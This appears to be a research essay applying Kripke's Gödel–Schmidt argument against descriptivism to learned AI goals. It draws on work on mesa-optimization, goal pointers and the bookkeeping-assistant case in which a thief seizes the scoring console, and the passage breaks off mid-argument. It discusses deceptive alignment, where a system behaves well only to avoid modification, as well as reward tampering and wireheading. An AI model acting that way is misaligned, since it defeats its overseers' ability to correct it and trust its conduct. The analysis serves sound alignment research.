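# Learned goals fixed by a description that the wrong entity can satisfy

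## A learned goal that picks out its object by description

An AI system that learns from examples and scores can end up with a goal that no programmer wrote down. That goal may pick out its object by description, so that the system aims at whatever fits a phrase such as "the source of my reward" or "the person in charge". What fits the description can change if a new person takes over the job or someone tampers with the machinery that delivers the reward. If the description alone determines the goal's object, the system then aims at whoever or whatever now fits, and this is not a mistake by the standard of its own goal.

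Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem with names. Descriptivism about names is the view that a name refers to whatever satisfies the description speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that names do not work this way. Descriptivism about goals is the parallel view that a goal is about whatever satisfies the description in it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, need to know whether learned goals have to work like this and, if so, what designers can do about it.

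### Reward, the training objective and the learned goal

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Instead of setting these values by hand, programmers choose a training objective, a criterion for scoring the system's performance, and run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a model at the end of this stage as having no particular goal, except perhaps prediction itself.

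Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning. The system acts, a person or a program scores the action with a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give the example of a system that picks up trash. If grabbing earns reward when trash is near, training strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing, whether or not the system has any idea that reward exists.

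So where would a goal come from? An early and much-used answer is that of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is no optimizer. It keeps the water in, but only because a person searched for a shape that would. A neural network can be like the bottle cap, a bundle of habits that happen to score well. Or training can produce a network that does its own planning, because planning is a good way to score well on hard tasks. The objective that such a network plans for is whatever objective happened to yield good performance in training. It may or may not match the training objective. (Their own terms are "base objective" for the training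 objective and "mesa-objective" for the learned goal.)

They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures with their own aims, some of whom choose not to have children. They offer this as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. They also give a cleaner example, in which a system learns to solve mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward. The difference shows up only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

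Mallen and Shlegeris write that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". Training strengthens an aim that reliably goes along with high reward, whether or not the designers intended it. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motivations that produce very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

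Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. They treat this as a model for predicting behaviour and don't claim that a network contains a distinct part that is the motive. Questions about description can be asked of a system that "wants" things only in this modest sense, because they require only that its behaviour follow one of two possible goals when the two favour different actions.

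### Containing the objective and pointing to it

If training continues until a system does well on a wide variety of tasks, the system must contain a good deal of information about what the training objective rewards. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two places where this information could be, the goal itself and the system's world model. The world model is the system's working picture of how things are, which may include a picture of its own training. The training algorithm builds information into the goal by rewriting parameters. Information can also reach the world model through the system's inputs, as the system reads and observes.

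A goal contains the training objective when it spells that objective out. If training rewards accurate, lawful and complete tax returns, a system with a contained goal has standards of accuracy, lawfulness and completeness built into what it aims at. A pointing goal amounts to "do whatever these people are scoring me on", and the world model supplies the details. In the 2019 paper's words, training has modified the objective to "point to" information that the system already has. The part of a learned goal that refers to something in the world model, instead of spelling the object out, is a goal pointer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system with a pointing goal corrigibly aligned, where "corrigible" means roughly "open to correction". They add that the system is corrigible with respect to the training objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions".

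A system can also do well in training without either sort of goal. A system that cares about something unrelated may work out that training will change it if it scores badly, so it does what training rewards until the threat has passed. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

Evan Hubinger, the paper's first listed author, compares the possibilities in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using an analogy he credits to Shlegeris. Imagine that God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about the Bible, whatever it says, and he studies it hard to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it because he does not want to go to hell. All three behave equally well. Luther is the one with the goal pointer, and his weakness is that he would follow a corrupted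 Bible with the same devotion.

The 2019 paper's main reason to expect training to produce a Luther is that a system can take less information to specify if it points to its objective instead of containing it. A system that contains the objective has to store all of it from the start, while a system that points can store a short reference and get the rest from its environment on each run. If training tends to find systems that take less information to specify, that is a reason to expect pointers, and it is a stronger reason when the objective is more complicated.

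Hubinger's talk also describes the order in which such a goal might develop. Early in training, a network being trained to collect gold coins has a crude coin detector and heads for whatever sets it off. Its world model keeps improving, because understanding the world helps with nearly everything. Eventually the world model represents what the training rewards more accurately than the detector does. Training can then improve performance by discarding the detector and connecting the system's choices to that better representation. Hubinger expects a new circuit to take over gradually from the old ones.

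There are also reasons to doubt that training will produce a pointer. A pointer is useful only if the system already has a model of the objective. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a serious obstacle, because a system with such a model may already have become deceptive, provided that it also has long-range aims and expects the threat of modification to end. A deceptive system scores well anyway, which removes most of the pressure to give it a pointer. Pointing also takes extra computation, because the system has to work out what the objective is, while a system that contains the objective can get on with the task. A training process that penalises slowness would therefore favour containment, though the paper leaves open how much extra computation pointing needs.

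The pointer also has to be the right one. Hubinger lists some candidates: whatever this computer encodes, whatever this human says, whatever the human sitting in that chair says, whatever Bob the head of the company says. Ordinarily these all give the same instructions, and training can only correct the choice in cases where they differ. He compares the system to a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother and does so through a simple rule, "the first thing I see". That is usually the mother, but if a human raised the duckling, it is the human. Hubinger's most important point here is that more knowledge does not help. The duckling may later find out which animal is its mother, but it will still care about the first thing it saw, because that is what the rule specifies.

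All of this is theory, and the 2019 paper is early work. Hubinger and colleagues chose to argue from general considerations instead of concrete examples, and they believed that the machine learning systems of their day did not produce dangerous cases. They called their analysis of which kind of goal prevails speculative. The considerations about length and speed favor different kinds of goal, and the paper gives no way to weigh them against each other. In his talk, Hubinger also describes a system as having a world model, a planner and a goal in separate compartments, but he says that real models may not look like that.

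Current AI agents match this account only loosely. According to *How to Count AIs*, an agent's goals are generalisations from its training data, the examples and rewards used in later training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. Any of these sources could introduce a description into the goal. The theoretical arguments make it plausible that a model could learn a goal that picks out its object by description, but whether any actual model has done so needs to be tested by experiment.

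### Wanting whoever fits and wanting someone in particular

A sailor wants to obey the captain, Ruiz. Ruiz then moves to another ship, and Osei takes command. If the sailor now takes orders from Osei, without feeling that he has changed his mind, then he wanted all along to obey whoever was captain. If he keeps writing to Ruiz for instructions, then he wanted to obey Ruiz herself, and "the captain" was just a convenient way to refer to her.

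Philosophers call the desire to obey whoever is captain *de dicto*, Latin for "about what is said", and the desire to obey Ruiz herself *de re*, "about the thing". The same words can report either one. A half-formal notation shows where the difference lies:

- *De dicto*: the sailor wants that [the x such that x is captain] he obeys x.
- *De re*: [the x such that x is captain] the sailor wants that he obeys x.

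In the *de dicto* line, the description is part of what the sailor wants. It applies afresh to every situation the want concerns, so if the captain changes, the sailor obeys the new one. In the *de re* line, the description only picks out Ruiz and is not part of what the sailor wants.

Michael Nelson's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) starts with an ambiguity that W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most of us do, or that he suspects a particular person, and only the second would interest the FBI.

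Another of Nelson's cases is closer to the situation of a trained system. Sally has purely general grounds for thinking that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, but he plays no part in her thinking, and her belief concerns him only because he happens to fit the description. Brenda has watched from her hotel room as Bill enjoyed himself, and her belief is plausibly about him. Philosophers disagree about how much contact with a person it takes to get from Sally's position to Brenda's. Some hold that any description that fits is enough. In 1969, David Kaplan required more, including what he called a vivid name for the person. A system that has received thousands of scores from one woman has had plenty of contact with her, of a sort, but its goal may still concern her only as Sally's belief concerns Bill, because she happens to fit a description.

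The forum post *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* applies the distinction to the values that an AI might pick up from people. A man who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county may mean a woman he already loves, or he may have nobody in mind and want whoever fits the description. An AI that learns by watching what humans care about faces the same ambiguity. Humans care about human suffering, and the AI could interpret this as concern for humans in particular or for anything that meets some standard humans happen to meet.

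Which reading is correct depends on the purpose. A navy needs sailors who obey whoever properly holds the command, so a sailor who will obey only Ruiz is a nuisance. A father who collects his daughter from school wants that particular girl, and he uses the description "the child in the blue coat" only to spot her in the crowd. If another child turns up in a blue coat, he should still take his daughter home.

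A description is a condition that a thing can meet or fail to meet, such as "is the captain" or "enters my scores". The satisfier of a description, in a given situation, is the entity that meets it. The intended referent of a goal is the entity that the designers wanted the goal to be about. A wrong satisfier is a satisfier that is not the intended referent. During an AI system's training, the satisfier and the intended referent are normally the same entity, in which case the system's conduct doesn't show whether its goal is *de dicto* or *de re*, as in the red door example.

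A goal could in principle pick out its object without a description. A system could keep a file on one particular person, attach its goal to that file, and continue to track her through any change of job or title. But something must still determine which person the file is about. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values, discusses the more general question of what the parts of a world model that matter to someone's values refer to in reality. Its example is wanting other people to be happy, as opposed to wanting them to look happy.

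### Deferential goals, reward-seeking goals and a bookkeeping assistant

A deferential goal is a goal to do what some described party wants. Luther has one, if the Bible counts as a statement of what God wants. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes deliberately building an agent with such a goal. The agent's whole purpose concerns its "principal", the party it answers to. In one of the paper's examples, the principal tells the agent to "make the house look nice". The agent guesses what this means, then cautiously considers whether the guess might be wrong. This design is attractive because the principal can correct such guesses, but it also makes the agent's behavior depend heavily on what makes someone the principal.

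An AI with a reward-seeking goal aims to receive reward, whatever produces it, and people's wishes matter to it only as a means. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that "wants high reward on the current episode", where an episode is a single attempt at a task. The reward channel is the whole path from a person's judgement to the number that training uses, and it consists of the person, a keyboard, some software and a stored value. Reward tampering means changing this channel instead of doing the rewarded task. Wireheading is the case in which an agent secures its own reward by taking over the channel.

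Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce an interest in reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Hubinger said in his talk that literally caring about the reward signal was probably unlikely. The signal might be the output of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and either is usually complicated to specify in terms of the agent's environment. He expected the goal to point to something more familiar, such as a human being. Both positions appeal to simplicity but differ over what is simple for a network to represent.

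In a hypothetical case, a small company trains an AI assistant to keep its books. The assistant enters invoices, matches payments to accounts and drafts the monthly statement. Alice, who runs the accounts department, reviews each piece of work and types a score from 0 to 10 at a console. Software passes the score to the training algorithm, which uses it as the reward.

After some months, the assistant is good at its job. It has also learned about its circumstances, including that its work receives scores and that the scores come from somewhere. Suppose training has given it a goal that concerns "the source of my reward". In the deferential version, the assistant aims to do what that source wants. In the reward-seeking version, it aims at the reward, and the source matters only because it supplies the reward.

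The company wanted an assistant that keeps the books the way Alice wants, so Alice is the intended referent. Throughout training, she enters every score herself, nobody else uses the console, and the assistant keeps the books as she likes.

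## Kripke's Gödel–Schmidt argument and the replies to it

A schoolgirl can talk about Napoleon although she has never met him and cannot point to him. Something must make him the person she is talking about, and the obvious candidate is what she knows about him. He was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo, and only one man did both. If names work this way, she uses "Napoleon" to refer to whoever fits that description, just as a sailor who wants to obey whoever holds the post uses "the captain".

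### Names as shorthand for descriptions

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, held that an ordinary name is an abbreviated or disguised description. Kripke set out to show that this is wrong in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, but he began by admitting how good the case for the view was. It explains how people can refer to the long dead. It also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be an astronomical discovery when both names refer to Venus, since people learned that the thing they saw in the evening was the thing they saw in the morning. And it makes sense of asking whether Aristotle existed, by treating this as asking whether any one Greek philosopher produced certain works.

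One difficulty is that people know different things about Aristotle. Frege himself noticed that one speaker might take the name to mean Plato's pupil who taught Alexander the Great, and another the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. John Searle answered in 1958 that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions and refers to whatever satisfies enough of them. Kripke restates this as a vote among the properties that the speaker believes Aristotle to have, in which some votes may count for more than others. If one object has most of the properties by weight, the name refers to it. If no object does, the name refers to nothing. The Frege–Russell theory is the case where a single property has all the votes.

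A description might give a name's meaning, so that "Aristotle" is a synonym of "the teacher of Alexander". Or it might only fix the name's reference, meaning that the speaker uses the description to settle whom the name refers to, but the description is not part of what the name means.

Kripke's modal argument, which concerns what could have been the case, is against the claim about meaning. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", it would be impossible for Aristotle not to have taught Alexander, but he could have done something else. A cluster of descriptions has the same problem, because he could have done none of the things he is famous for.

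His argument from ignorance also counts against the weaker claim that descriptions fix reference. A man in the street may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", and he doesn't think this describes only one person. He can still use "Feynman" as a name for Feynman.

That leaves the speaker who does have a description that fits exactly one person. The Gödel–Schmidt argument is about this speaker.

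### The stolen theorem

Kurt Gödel is famous for proving the incompleteness of arithmetic, which means roughly that no consistent and workable list of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers. Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually proved the theorem, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has received the credit ever since. Kripke then asks whether someone who knows only that "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is talking about Gödel or Schmidt when he uses the name "Gödel".

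Sider's teaching handout *Kripke against Descriptivism* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. If the description theory is true, a name refers to whoever alone satisfies the description that the speaker associates with it.
2. The speaker associates "Gödel" with "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and with nothing else that would pick anyone out.
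3. In the story, Schmidt alone satisfies that description.
4. So if the description theory is true, the speaker refers to Schmidt when he says "Gödel".
5. The speaker refers to Gödel.
6. So the description theory is false.

Step 3 is true by stipulation in the story. Defenders of description theories mostly attack step 2, by looking for some other description the speaker has in mind. Only step 5 seems to rest on intuition, and Kripke offers little more than "We simply are not" in support of it when he first states it.

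Kripke also gives real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano had said so in a footnote that everybody ignored. If so, the description theory implies that people who know only this about Peano have been talking about Dedekind. It also implies that people who think of Columbus as the first man to realise that the earth is round have been talking about some ancient Greek. In another case, nobody fits the description. Suppose nobody proved the theorem, and the proof appeared on a sheet of paper through a random scattering of atoms while Gödel happened to be standing there. On the description theory, "Gödel" would then refer to nobody, but Kripke thinks it would still refer to Gödel.

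Heck argues in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* that step 5 doesn't depend on intuition. Suppose John is taking a logic class from Toni, who knows a great deal about Gödel. On Monday she tells the class that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and later in the week she adds that he was Austrian and studied in Vienna. Suppose the later information is also true of Schmidt. If John's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, then none of the beliefs he formed in class are about the man Toni was discussing, and even the true ones can't count as knowledge he got from her. The following Monday, Toni announces that somebody else proved the theorem. According to the description theory, John should hear this as a contradiction, like being told that the winner of the race didn't win it, but real students conclude instead that they had some wrong information about Gödel.

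Heck also changes the order of the week's events. Toni starts with "Gödel was a mathematician", and by Thursday John knows several things about Gödel, none of which singles him out. If the argument from ignorance is sound, John can refer to Gödel anyway. On Friday Toni tells him that Gödel proved the theorem. It would be very odd if this one new belief, which is true only of Schmidt, stopped John from referring to Gödel and turned all his other beliefs into beliefs about Schmidt. This version depends on the argument from ignorance, but it replaces a quick verdict on a strange story with the easily observed fact that people use names to learn from one another.

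### An initial naming and a chain of use

Kripke offers a different picture in place of the vote. A baby is born and its parents name it. They talk about the child to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone who heard "Feynman" in the marketplace and has forgotten from whom still refers to Feynman, because his use of the name goes back through these people to Feynman himself. He may know little about Feynman or be quite wrong about him. Philosophers call this the causal-historical view.

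Each new speaker must intend, when he learns the name, to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark has a causal connection to the emperor, but he lacks this intention, so his "Napoleon" names the aardvark.

Kripke claimed only that the chain picture was better than the description picture, not that it was a finished theory. A chain also connects children's use of "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but the children probably aren't talking about the saint. Similarly, a teacher might tell the class that "George Smith" squared the circle, having made the person up and given him a neighbour's name because it was the first that came to mind. It isn't clear that the pupils would then have a false belief about the neighbour. So some chains preserve reference and others don't, and Kripke gave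 no general rule for telling them apart.

### Meaning whoever did it

The conclusion is about how people usually use names, and Kripke allows exceptions. He imagines a man alone in a room who resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever really proved the theorem. "Now you can do this if you want to," Kripke says. If the man sticks to his resolution and Schmidt proved the theorem, his "Gödel" refers to Schmidt.

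This is a large concession. When the fraud comes to light, the man can properly say, by his own usage, that Gödel turned up dead in Vienna. He isn't confused or mistaken about anybody's identity, and nothing about names as such rules out his usage. Whether "Gödel" refers to Gödel or to Schmidt depends on how the speaker is using the name.

Some real names do have their reference fixed by a description. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbits of other planets, and if he named it "Neptune" before anyone had seen it, he had only that description to identify it. Kripke holds that even in these cases the description only fixes the reference and is not a synonym of the name. Le Verrier could have said that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier,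 it would not have caused the disturbances. He would have been talking about the same planet in a situation where it didn't fit the description. The description picks out the object that actually fits it, and the name then designates that object in every possible situation. Kripke calls such a term a rigid designator.

Heck points out that if John stipulates that "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the theorem, his word and Toni's merely sound alike, as the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that holds money do. Nothing she says about Gödel bears on his beliefs unless he also has reason to think that her Gödel and his are the same man. Ordinary conversation doesn't rely on such extra premises, which is a reason to think that few people stipulate in this way. The policemen and the astronomer didn't face this problem, because there was no earlier user of the name for them to learn it from.

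### What the speaker means and what the words mean

Ordinary uses of a name are easy to mistake for stipulations because speakers often do have "whoever did it" in mind. Keith Donnellan described something similar for descriptions in 1966. You see a man at a party holding a tulip-shaped glass and ask who the man drinking champagne is, but he is drinking sparkling water. Donnellan held that you have still asked about that man, even if somebody in the next room really is drinking champagne, and he called this a referential use of the description. Heck adds a contrasting case, an attributive use, in which you merely smell champagne, would like some, and ask who is drinking it. You are asking about whoever that is, and the man with the water is irrelevant.

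Philosophers disagree about how to explain the difference. Kripke wanted to explain it without supposing that descriptions are ambiguous. In his example, two men see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves. In a sense they have referred to Smith, but "Jones" is still the name of Jones. Kripke later called Smith the speaker's referent, the person they had in mind and meant to say something about, and Jones the semantic referent, the person the name stands for in their language. For a description, the semantic referent is whatever uniquely satisfies it. So in the party case the semantic referent is the person actually drinking champagne, and the speaker's referent is the man with the water. Others, including Michael Devitt, think the description itself has a second meaning here.

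Names may also have attributive uses. When a mathematician reading the proof says, "Gödel used a diagonal argument in this step," she seems to be talking about whoever wrote the proof. Kripke allows that her main interest may be in that person, and that in some sense she refers to him. But he predicts that she will withdraw her use of the name when she learns about Schmidt. The man who made the private resolution would not withdraw his.

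*In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2012) turns this into a test. A woman thinks of Aristotle only as the person who wrote *The Republic*, and she remarks that Aristotle commits a logical fallacy in a certain passage of it. The passage does contain the fallacy, but she then learns that Plato wrote the book. If she was using "Aristotle" as a name for whoever wrote it, she should insist that her remark was literally true, although she may now choose other words. If she was using it as a name for Aristotle, she should take the remark back, perhaps adding that what she had meant to say was right. Her original remark may look the same in both cases, so only her response to the correction shows how she was using the name.

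### Finding a better description

A defender of the description theory can agree that "Gödel" refers to Gödel in Kripke's story and argue that the story uses the wrong description. On Searle's cluster view, for example, perhaps the speaker also believes that Gödel was a logician and published the proof, and these beliefs together outweigh the belief that he wrote it. This reply may work for a particular speaker, but a changed story can defeat it. Kripke notes that, with a few more invented details, "the man who published the discovery" would be false of Gödel too. As long as the cluster consists of things a person did, somebody else could have done most of them.

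A more promising description is "the man whom most people credit with the theorem", which in the story picks out Gödel. Kripke has two objections. First, attributions can change without the speaker's knowledge. Suppose most people now correctly credit Dedekind with the axioms of arithmetic, but one speaker has picked up the old belief that they are Peano's. That speaker still refers to Peano when using the name "Peano". Second, the description is circular, because people must already be able to refer to Gödel to credit him with the theorem. If everyone used "Gödel" to mean "the man to whom we attribute the theorem", they would be attributing the theorem to the man to whom they attribute it, without identifying him.

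Kripke requires of any theory of reference that the properties that are supposed to determine what a name refers to not depend on the name already having a referent. In his simplest example, a speaker decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk", which does not determine whom the name refers to.

P. F. Strawson had suggested a way round this in a footnote. One speaker's reference can depend on another's, so by "Gödel" I can mean the man Joe calls "Gödel", and Joe can depend on Harry in turn. Kripke replied that speakers forget or misremember their sources. In his example, a man learned "Cicero" from Smith and others, who used it for the Roman orator, but he now wrongly thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If Strawson's suggestion makes him refer to whomever Jones calls "Cicero", then he refers to the spy. Kripke thinks he refers to the orator, because reference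 depends on how the name actually reached him rather than on how he thinks it did.

### Putting the chain into the description

Causal descriptivists, including Frederick Kroon and David Lewis, go one step further than Strawson by letting the description mention the chain itself. Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, give a version drawn from the work of David Chalmers and Frank Jackson. In this version, a speaker associates "Feynman" with the property of being the person called "Feynman" by those from whom she acquired the name. She needn't be able to say this, because the association may be only implicit in how she forms and revises her beliefs.

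This deals with the standard cases. The man in the street who can't tell the physicists Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann apart can still know that one is called "Feynman" and the other "Gell-Mann". The people from whom John got "Gödel" were using it for Gödel, so John refers to Gödel, not Schmidt. Step 2 of the argument is then false, since John has had another description all along. The Cicero case doesn't seem to be a problem either, because the description concerns the people from whom the speaker really got the name, even if he is mistaken about who they were.

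The description mentions other people's reference, so it would be circular if everyone relied only on everyone else. The whole community would then be in the position of the man with "Glunk". The description avoids this circularity if the borrowing ends with somebody who fixed the reference in another way, such as a parent looking at a baby. Kripke objected that a speaker can't be sure that the borrowing won't run in a circle. A causal descriptivist can answer that the borrowing only has to end somewhere, whether or not the speaker can be sure that it does. But he can't claim to have explained reference wholly in terms of descriptions that don't use the notion of reference.

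Another worry is that the description may play no part in fixing reference. Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that any complete theory of reference, if it doesn't itself use the notion of reference, automatically supplies a description. Gödel uniquely satisfies whatever conditions the theory sets for being the referent of "Gödel". Kripke doubted that such a theory exists, and he added that even if one did, its description would be nothing like those that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind. A causal descriptivist therefore has to show that people refer to Gödel because they have this description, and that the causal chain wouldn't fix the reference by itself. Causal descriptivists also inherit a problem that Kripke left unsolved. If "Santa Claus" shows that a chain can lead back to the wrong person, then a description that merely reports the chain will pick out the wrong person too.

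### An argument from Kripke's own concession

Kipper and Soysal try to show that the description does determine what the name refers to, starting from claims Kripke himself accepted. The case of the man with the private resolution shows that a speaker who intends a name to refer to whatever has a certain property thereby makes it do so. The aardvark case shows that a chain can't determine what a speaker refers to unless he intends to follow it. They generalise this to say that an outside relation can determine what a word refers to only if the speaker intends the word to refer to whatever stands in that relation.

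Together, these claims imply descriptivism. Suppose a causal chain determines that John's "Gödel" refers to Gödel. Then John must intend the name to refer to whoever is at the origin of that chain. But being at the origin of the chain is a property, and intending to refer to whatever has a property is enough to secure reference. So John's case is like that of the man in the room, except that the property is different. Searle had argued in 1983 that Kripke's concession makes his causal theory collapse into descriptivism in this way.

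The weak point is the claim that John must have such an intention. Devitt holds that a speaker needs the intention only when he first borrows the name. Kipper and Soysal reply that people can change what they mean by a word at any time. They use an example from Tyler Burge, in which a patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis is a disease of the joints. He intends to use the word as doctors do, so he is wrong. If he later decided to use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, he would mean something else by it, whatever he intended when he first learned it.

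This shows only that a contrary intention can break the link to the chain. Kipper and Soysal need more, because an opponent can say that the chain determines reference by default, whenever the speaker has no contrary intention. They consider this the opponent's best reply and try to block it by redefining intention. They propose that intending a name for whatever has a certain property means being disposed to adjust one's beliefs to any information about the thing that has it. On this definition, no speaker is neutral about the chain. Suppose Ella learns that the person at the origin of her use of "Gödel" won the Einstein award. If she becomes more confident that Gödel won it, she intends the name for whoever is at the origin of her use. If she doesn't, she treats the chain as irrelevant, and then it's hard to see how it could determine what she means.

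Much depends on the definition here. Ella would plausibly revise her beliefs in this way, but a causal theorist will expect that too. If the chain determines whom she is talking about, and she has some grasp of how names work, she will naturally treat news about the origin of the chain as news about Gödel. Her dispositions could result from the way the name refers, rather than being what makes it refer. Kipper and Soysal reply to several objections, but the dispositions alone are compatible with both explanations.

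Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't restore the theory Kripke attacked. It implies that ordinary speakers have descriptions about where they got a name, so John still refers to Gödel. The man in the room still refers to Schmidt.

### Asking people in New Jersey and Hong Kong

For three decades philosophers mostly took Kripke's verdict on the Gödel case for granted. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) asked whether the verdict was as universal as philosophers had assumed. Work in cultural psychology had suggested that Westerners rely more on causation when they classify things, and East Asians more on similarity, so they predicted that Westerners would side with Kripke more often than East Asians would.

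Undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong read four short stories, all in English. After exclusions, 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants remained. In one story, John has learned in college that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem and has heard nothing else about him. The reader then learns that Schmidt proved the theorem and Gödel stole his manuscript. Participants chose whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about (A) the real discoverer of the theorem or (B) the man who stole the manuscript and claimed the work as his own. A second story had the same structure but concerned Tsu Ch'ung Chih, an astronomer who supposedly stole the discovery of the exact times of the solstices.

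Each answer (B) earned one point, so a participant could score from 0 to 2 on this pair of stories. The Western average was 1.13 and the Chinese average 0.63, a statistically significant difference. Heck cites percentages from a later paper by Edouard Machery: 58% of the Westerners and 29% of the East Asians gave Kripke's answer. On the other two stories, about names whose associated descriptions fit nobody, the groups didn't differ significantly (1.23 and 1.32). The researchers suggested that these stories may have been too long, or that neither group liked to say that a speaker was talking about no one.

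| | Western participants | Chinese participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 31 | 41 |
| Average score, stolen discovery (out of 2) | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Average score, description fits nobody (out of 2) | 1.23 | 1.32 |

Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not assume everyone shares their reactions. The samples were small, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown what caused the difference between the groups. But there was also striking disagreement within each group, with only 58% of the Western students giving Kripke's answer.

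*Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of replications of the study. Pooling the answers can't settle how participants understood the question, which many critics think is the main problem. "Whom is John talking about?" could be a question about semantic reference, which is Kripke's subject, or about the person John has in mind. Heck tried the same wording with a description instead of a name. Grace, aged ten, believes her neighbour Bob's false stories that he used to play professional baseball. An old woman in the same building, whom Grace has never met, did play professionally. Participants were asked whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". Of 39 people, 38 chose Bob, although the phrase is true only of the woman. They were evidently answering a question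 about whom Grace had in mind, rather than what her words referred to.

Machery, Justin Sytsma and Max Deutsch had tried to remove the ambiguity by asking whom John is "actually talking about", regardless of whom he intends to talk about. The results hardly changed. Heck doubted that the new wording worked and gave 43 first-year students a similar question about a man whom two people mistake for their neighbour. Twenty-three students chose the man the two people saw, and twenty chose the neighbour whose name they used. The split was close to chance, so the new wording did little to remove the ambiguity, at least for these students.

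In a further version, Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch had John remark that Gödel probably got a huge number of awards for the theorem, which could be true only of the thief. In this version, 74% of the American and 56% of the Chinese participants gave Kripke's answer. Both figures were higher than in 2004, but a gap remained. Heck objects that John, who doesn't know about the theft, intends to talk both about the man who proved the theorem and about the man who became famous for it, and supposes they are the same man. Participants can treat either intention as the one that counts. This is a good reason not to read their answers as judgments about semantic reference. It doesn't explain why the two groups would choose differently, and Heck leaves open whether their intuitions really differ.

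Ding and Liu (2022), in *Kripke's Gödel case*, find a different ambiguity in the description itself. People may associate a name with a brute fact, such as who worked out the proof, or with a social fact, such as who has the standing of its discoverer. Their experiments indicate that this affects the proportion of participants who count as Kripkean, since a participant can take the name to refer to the thief because he fits a description. They don't dispute the cultural difference, and they report more East Asian descriptivists than Machery and colleagues had expected. Ichikawa and colleagues make a related point about causal descriptivists, who would also answer (B). The experiment can therefore count against the view that names refer through descriptions of famous deeds, without separating Kripke's view from every form of descriptivism.

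Some critics prefer to observe how people use names rather than ask them about reference. In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) used elicited production, in which participants produce their own sentences. They report that the results count decisively against classical description theories. This is better evidence about names than a questionnaire asking whom a speaker is talking about, because participants don't need a theory of what they are doing.

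Ichikawa and colleagues think that less depends on the Gödel case than Machery and colleagues supposed. Before Kripke tells the story, he uses Feynman and similar cases to argue that descriptions don't fix reference in general, and he accepts that they sometimes do, as with Neptune. The story bears on how often they do, and in particular on whether having a description that fits exactly one person is enough to make a name refer to whoever fits it. If Kripke were wrong about the case, there would be somewhat more names like "Neptune" than he thought. A student in Hong Kong who does use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem would be doing what the man in the room does, and in the story the student would be talking about Schmidt.

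## The argument restated for goals instead of names

Suppose Mallory steals Alice's password and locks her out of the scoring console. Mallory then reviews the bookkeeping assistant's work and enters the scores. She gives a 10 when the assistant pays invoices from a company she owns and a 0 when it queries them. The assistant's deferential goal is to do what the source of its reward wants. "The source of its reward" can mean several things, but for now it means "the person who enters my scores". Mallory now fits that description instead of Alice.

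In Kripke's argument restated for goals, Alice takes Gödel's place as the person everyone had in mind, and Mallory takes Schmidt's as the person who fits the description. Let D be the description in the goal pointer.

1. In any situation, the object of the agent's goal is whatever satisfies D in that situation.
2. During training, only the intended referent satisfied D.
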